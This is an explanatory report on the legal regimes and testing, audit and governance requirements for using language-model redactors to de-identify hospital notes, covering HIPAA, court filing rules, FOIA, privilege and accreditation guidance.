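Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to redact documents they file in US federal civil cases. A filing may show only the last four digits of a social security or financial account number, only the year of a birth date, and only the initials of a child. The person who files is responsible for the redaction, and court clerks don't check it.

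Rule 5.2's list is far shorter than HIPAA's. It doesn't require a lawyer to remove anything from Ruth Adeyemi's note, although a court order or another privacy law might require redactions. The last four digits of a social security number may stay in a court filing but not in a Safe Harbor release. A redactor that correctly applies one rule can therefore be unsuitable for the other.

Public bodies must also avoid redacting too much. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and usually has to mark where it deleted text and under which exemption. Surrogates would be unsuitable because they hide the deletions and put false statements into a public record. If a requester sues, the agency has to justify what it withheld, and it can't justify withholding a particular sentence by citing a model's precision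 score.

Redaction can fail even when the right passages are marked. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a PDF with black boxes over several passages. They had covered the text without deleting it, and reporters recovered it by copying and pasting. The hidden text disclosed the special counsel's allegation that Manafort had lied about sharing polling data. The redaction would have received a perfect score on a test that compared the marked passages with a gold standard. Testing therefore has to cover the finished file, including any hidden text.

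### Privileged documents

Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the holder of a privilege keep it after an accidental disclosure if they took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and prompt, reasonable steps to correct it. The holder in the Maryland case did not meet the first condition.

According to the committee's explanation of the rule, using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as taking reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. Lawyers do not have to recheck everything they have handed over, but they must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. A documented audit should help them show that they took reasonable steps, and so should help them much more than it helps a hospital under Safe Harbor. It could also hurt them if it showed that the model missed a third of privileged documents and they still sent out the documents it had not flagged.

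Lawyers can avoid much of this argument by asking the judge for an order under Rule 502(d), which can preserve the privilege however careless the disclosure was. The other side still knows what it has read, so the miss rate still matters to the client.

### The regimes compared

Safe Harbor is closest to the card rules in this table, while Expert Determination is closer to the EU's likelihood test.

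| Regime | What counts as failure | Output or care? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK anonymisation | Someone could realistically identify a person | Output, given who receives it | Documented identification tests, repeated over time |
| GDPR security, for text kept as personal data | Safeguards too weak for the risk | Care | Regular tests, including miss rates |
| US model risk guidance | Poor testing, or performance outside the bank's own limits; not enforceable by itself | Care | Validation, monitoring and inventory records |
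| PCI DSS | A readable card number in storage | Output | Searches of stored data and a record of fixes |
| Rule 5.2 court filings | More of a listed identifier than the rule permits | Output | A check of the finished file |
| Freedom of Information Act | Withholding text without a valid exemption, or exposing protected details | Output | A reason for each deletion |
| Rule 502(b) privilege | Careless disclosure or slow correction | Care | Records of screening and prompt recall |

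## What should be required before a redactor goes live and while it runs?

Before a hospital relies on a redactor, it should write down how much the redactor may miss and who will read the output, and test the redactor on the hospital's own notes. Once the redactor is live, the hospital should run only the version it tested, repeat the test on a schedule and after every change, and have a way to get leaked text back. US law requires hospitals to secure the machine that runs the redactor, and official guidance covers much of the testing and oversight, but neither covers all of these steps.

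An organization that buys or downloads a well-known model still has to do all of this work. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as one component of a larger system and says it is not "a compliance certification" or a substitute for reviewing policy where the stakes are high.

### What the Security Rule demands of the machine

The redaction server holds raw notes, so covered entities and business associates that run it must follow the HIPAA Security Rule (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*).

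A hospital must carry out a risk analysis, an assessment of what could expose, corrupt or block access to its electronic PHI. For a redactor, the hospital has to find every copy of the raw text, including temporary files, backups and the gold standard. The analysis should also cover the key that generates surrogates and any language model fine-tuned on raw notes, because such models can sometimes reproduce their training text.

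The rule also requires audit controls, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines as mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic PHI. A log of who submitted notes and who changed the settings would meet the recording requirement, but someone also has to read the log. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the hospital to remove the PHI from the workstation's storage before another department reuses the workstation.

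These duties don't cover accuracy, so a well-secured server can still release text full of names. But enforcement has focused on security. In June, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation.

HHS proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to Bradley's *Top 10 takeaways from the new HIPAA security rule NPRM* (2025), the current rule doesn't require a formal inventory of equipment and data, but the proposal would require one, updated at least once a year. Mondaq's *Proposed Changes to HIPAA Security Rule* adds that the inventory would include AI software, and that the risk analysis should consider how much PHI an AI tool reads and who receives its output.

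According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS has moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it under "long term actions". The firm expects only some of the proposals to survive. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of medical record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that one proposal would tie passwords and encryption to outside standards without naming those standards. A hospital can add its redaction server to an inventory in a few minutes, without waiting for the final rule.

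### What the guidance adds

*De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed advice on overseeing de-identification. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, but other organisations can use it too. It recommends a disclosure review board, a group of legal experts, technical experts and managers who decide whether data may leave the organisation. Applicants describe the data, the method, the risk of identification, and a plan for detecting and limiting any harm.

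The board can approve a release in two steps, first the method and then the result, because a method that looked sound may still produce unsafe data. The people who did the de-identification shouldn't review the result, and every approval should expire. Garfinkel and colleagues also say that de-identification software has no widely accepted performance standard or certification procedure. A hospital therefore has to set its own limit on leaks.

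Most of their advice concerns tables, but in a short passage on free text they warn that methods from the 1980s and 1990s may no longer protect people now that search engines and social media exist.

ISO/IEC 27559, an international standard from 2022, has a similar structure. An organisation assesses the setting in which others will use the data, then the data, then the chance that someone could be identified from it. The organisation also sets up governance for before and after the release. The standard is a framework and does not set an acceptable miss rate for a redactor.

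US hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits and certifies more than 22,000 health care organisations and programmes. In 2024 it began a voluntary certification for reusing patient data, which covers the de-identification process, data controls and oversight (Joint Commission, 2023). In 2025 it and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which advises hospitals to put someone with technical expertise in charge, test tools on local data, and keep monitoring them.

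A certification in responsible AI use followed in June 2026, and Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) became the first health system to earn it. The programme doesn't validate individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a redactor that often misses patients' names.

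How often a redactor is checked should depend on who reads its output. The 2025 guidance instead suggests frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions and only periodic ones for administrative tools. A redactor never affects treatment, so a hospital following this advice might rarely check it, although one bad update could expose thousands of patients' information.

### Requirements before first use

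In the tables below, "law" means HIPAA, and "guidance" means advice from a public body, an accreditor or the model's developer. A "proposal" goes beyond both but is supported by test results or by how redactors fail.

| Requirement | Failure it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A written claim that names the type of text, the readers and the highest acceptable leak rate | Staff use the redactor for text or readers that nobody considered | Guidance (Garfinkel and colleagues); the leak rate is a proposal |
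| A test on the hospital's own notes | Recall is lower than in the developer's tests | Guidance (Joint Commission and CHAI; de Bourcy and colleagues) |
| A list of local names, abbreviations and number formats | The model takes "LGH" for a medical term | Proposal, from results in Burkin and Palacios and colleagues |
| A chosen operating point | The default setting misses or removes too much | Guidance (de Bourcy and colleagues) |
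| Frozen versions of the model, prompt, settings and code | The hospital tests one system and runs another | Proposal, from results in Burkin |
| A full stop when any component fails | A half-cleaned note looks finished | Proposal, from the design in Burkin |
| Human review where a miss could do serious harm | An obvious leak goes out unread | Guidance (de Bourcy and colleagues) |
| Risk analysis, audit controls and secure disposal | Someone obtains the raw notes | Law |

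If the hospital uses Expert Determination, the law also requires part of the first item, because the expert has to document the risk for the anticipated recipients.

A list of local names can greatly improve a redactor's recall. Burkin reports that the hospital list in the rule-based redactor deid raised recall by 11 points on the notes it was built for. Burkin didn't test such a list with a language model, which might already catch many of the same names.

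De Bourcy and colleagues consider it misuse to rely on Privacy Filter's default operating point without testing it on the user's own kind of text. If the test goes badly, fine-tuning may help. OpenAI reports that training on a small amount of specialised text raised the model's F1 score from 54% to 96% on one benchmark. The hospital would need a separate set of notes for the final test, because a model tends to do better on notes it has trained on.

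As well as freezing the model file, a hospital should record the whole configuration, including the server software and a digest of the model file (a short code that changes if the file does), because prompts and small settings can also change the results. The same prompt can affect two models differently. When Burkin added forty worked examples to a prompt that had none, recall stayed at 95.9% for Google's Gemma but fell from 96.6% to 93.4% for another model, Ministral. Switching off a few general-purpose recognisers in the clinical tagger's software raised precision from 5% to 55% and lowered recall by two points.

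Staff can test whether the redactor stops all output when a detector fails. They switch off one detector, submit a fictional note, and confirm that nothing comes out. If they never try this, they may not learn that the stop doesn't work until a detector crashes overnight.

### Requirements while it runs

| Requirement | Failure it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that record activity but not identifiers | The log becomes another copy of the PHI | Law requires the log; keeping identifiers out is a proposal |
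| Repeat audits on a schedule | The notes change while the software stays the same | Guidance (Joint Commission and CHAI) |
| A new test after a change of model, template or recipient | The old result no longer applies | Guidance for model updates; proposal for the other two |
| A route for recalling leaked text | Copies of an exposed name stay in use | Guidance on planning for re-identification (Garfinkel and colleagues); the recall itself is a proposal |
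| A named owner | Nobody acts on a warning | Guidance (Joint Commission and CHAI) |

A useful log entry contains the note's reference number, the user, the time, the software version and the number of removals in each category. None of this reveals a patient's name, provided the reference number isn't the patient's record number. The program that runs the language model may also log prompts, which contain parts of raw notes, so someone has to check that log too. Staff who investigate a missed redaction need to see the text. They can keep these examples in a restricted folder and delete them once they have fixed the problem.

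**Audit schedule.** NIST's AI risk playbook advises organisations to set the frequency of audits in their policies but doesn't suggest one. The right interval depends on how much text an organisation releases between audits. Suppose LGH releases 1,000 letters a week and a new letter template raises the leak rate from 0.5% to 2% just after an audit. About 195 extra leaking letters would go out before the next audit if audits were quarterly, compared with about 60 if they were every four weeks. LGH could avoid most of these leaks by holding each batch until it has passed an audit, if its researchers can wait.

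Software can detect large problems between audits by counting removals. If the redactor usually removes 300 phone numbers a week and suddenly removes 40, the switchboard may have changed its number format. Counting won't reveal small problems. If a redactor removes about 2,000 names a week, the count could vary by roughly 90 through chance alone, so nobody would notice if the redactor began missing 20 more a week.

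**Changes.** The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals have vendors tell them about updates that might call for an unplanned check. With a local model, the hospital's own staff are more likely to make the change, perhaps during a routine server update. The owner should therefore approve every update to the server and keep the old version so staff can restore it if the new one fails the test.

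A new letter template needs a test even if the software hasn't changed, because the redactor can miss the hospital name in a redesigned letterhead and repeat the error across thousands of letters. A new recipient may call for a stricter limit on leaks, even if the recall test results still apply.

A hospital can recall released text only if it knows who has it. Garfinkel and colleagues recommend archiving the exact files released, with a recorded digest or signature that identifies the definitive version. For data sent to outsiders, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend agreements that limit how recipients use the data, forbid re-identification and give the hospital a right to audit. A hospital should also require recipients to report leaked identifiers and delete files on request, which their list doesn't include.

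A researcher who finds "Adeyemi" in a letter should report the file and line number without repeating the name in an email. LGH should then search everything it has released for "Adeyemi", ask every recipient of an affected file to replace it, and start the breach assessment that HIPAA requires if the disclosure wasn't permitted. It should also find out why the redactor missed the name, since the same cause may have exposed other patients.

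A redactor needs an owner with the authority to stop releases without first asking the researchers who are waiting for the data. The Security Rule already requires a hospital to name a security official, but that person may know nothing about recall.

### Three uses of the same redactor

Suppose quality improvement staff at LGH want to search its redacted notes, approved researchers want to study them in a secure environment, and a university wants to publish 10,000 of them. The limits in this table are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones.

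| | Internal search | Secure research environment | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the text | Still PHI | Limited data set, or certified by an expert | De-identified |
| Highest acceptable share of notes with a direct identifier | 5% | 1% | None that a reader can find |
| Reading before first use | 74 notes, no leaks | 373 notes, no leaks | Every note, by two people |
| Operating point | Fewer needless removals | Fewer misses | Fewest possible misses |
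| Repeat audit | Yearly and after changes | Quarterly and after changes | Before every release |
| Approval | Owner | Review board | Review board, for the method and then the result |

The numbers of notes for the first two uses assume that reviewers catch 80% of leaks.

HIPAA already lets the hospital use PHI for quality improvement, so in internal search the redactor only reduces how much of it staff see. A missed name is a minor failure here, but a needless removal could hide the case someone is looking for, so the precision-first version of Burkin's software would suit this use.

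The research environment adds readers who have no role in the patients' care. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest judging such projects with the Five Safes, a British framework for assessing the project, people, data, setting and outputs separately. A serious weakness in one of these can be enough to stop a project. LGH can vet the researchers, block them from bringing in other data, and check whatever they take out, so the redactor doesn't have to provide all the protection. Output checks should cover quotations from notes as well as tables of results.

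With a public release, LGH can't choose the readers, control the setting or check the outputs. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that recalling data from the internet may be impossible. The text itself therefore has to be safe, and even having people read every note may not make it safe. In the earlier example of 10,000 notes, the redactor missed about 740 identifiers. If two readers together caught 94% of those, about 44 would remain. At 87 seconds per note, each reader would need about 240 hours.

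LGH should also hire people to try to identify the patients. The key result is the conditional re-identification rate, Garfinkel and colleagues' term for the share of suspected matches that turn out to be right. If the testers name 20 patients and get 5 right, they have identified only 0.05% of the patients, but their conditional rate is 25%. An attacker who is right one time in four can do real harm, so a high conditional rate is a reason not to publish even when few patients are identified.

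For most hospitals, the sensible decision is not to publish real notes. The university could work in the research environment instead, or LGH could publish invented notes. If a model trained on real notes writes the invented ones, they need checking too, because the model may reproduce a real patient's details.

### Can a small hospital afford this?

At 87 seconds per note, reading the 373 notes in an audit takes about nine hours, so four audits a year take 36 hours. Separate samples for five types of letter would raise the yearly total to 180 hours, and supporting a claim of "fewer than 0.1%" would take about 90 hours for a single audit. Finding someone who can draw the samples, interpret the results and maintain the model is harder than doing the reading.

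The Joint Commission ran into the same problem when designing its AI certification. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that an early draft was more prescriptive about who should oversee AI. The commission dropped that approach after considering small hospitals where the chief operating officer might also fix the boiler, and now lets each organisation decide how to assign the roles. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, points its members to free templates from CHAI that smaller organisations can adapt.

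Templates help with policies but can't measure a miss rate. Small hospitals could share much of the testing. One group could compare models, choose a configuration, check that it stops when a component fails, and publish the frozen version with audit instructions. Each hospital would read its own redacted notes and send only the counts to the others, so no PHI would leave the hospital.

Suppose 20 hospitals each read 150 notes and find no leaks. If the reviewers catch every leak, the 3,000 notes together support an average leak rate below 0.1%, which no hospital would have the resources to show alone. But the average would also be 0.1% if one hospital leaked in 2% of its notes and the other 19 in none. That hospital would probably find the problem in its own 150 notes, which would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. Every hospital should therefore check its own result as well as the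 pooled one. A hospital's 150 clean notes alone support a leak rate below 2%, which would be enough for internal search but not for the research environment in the table.

Pooling also can't replace the local list or the hospital's own audit, because a redactor can do much worse at a new site, as Stanford's small model did. A hospital that can't spare nine hours for an audit can still use a redactor for internal search, but it shouldn't send the redacted text to anyone outside.
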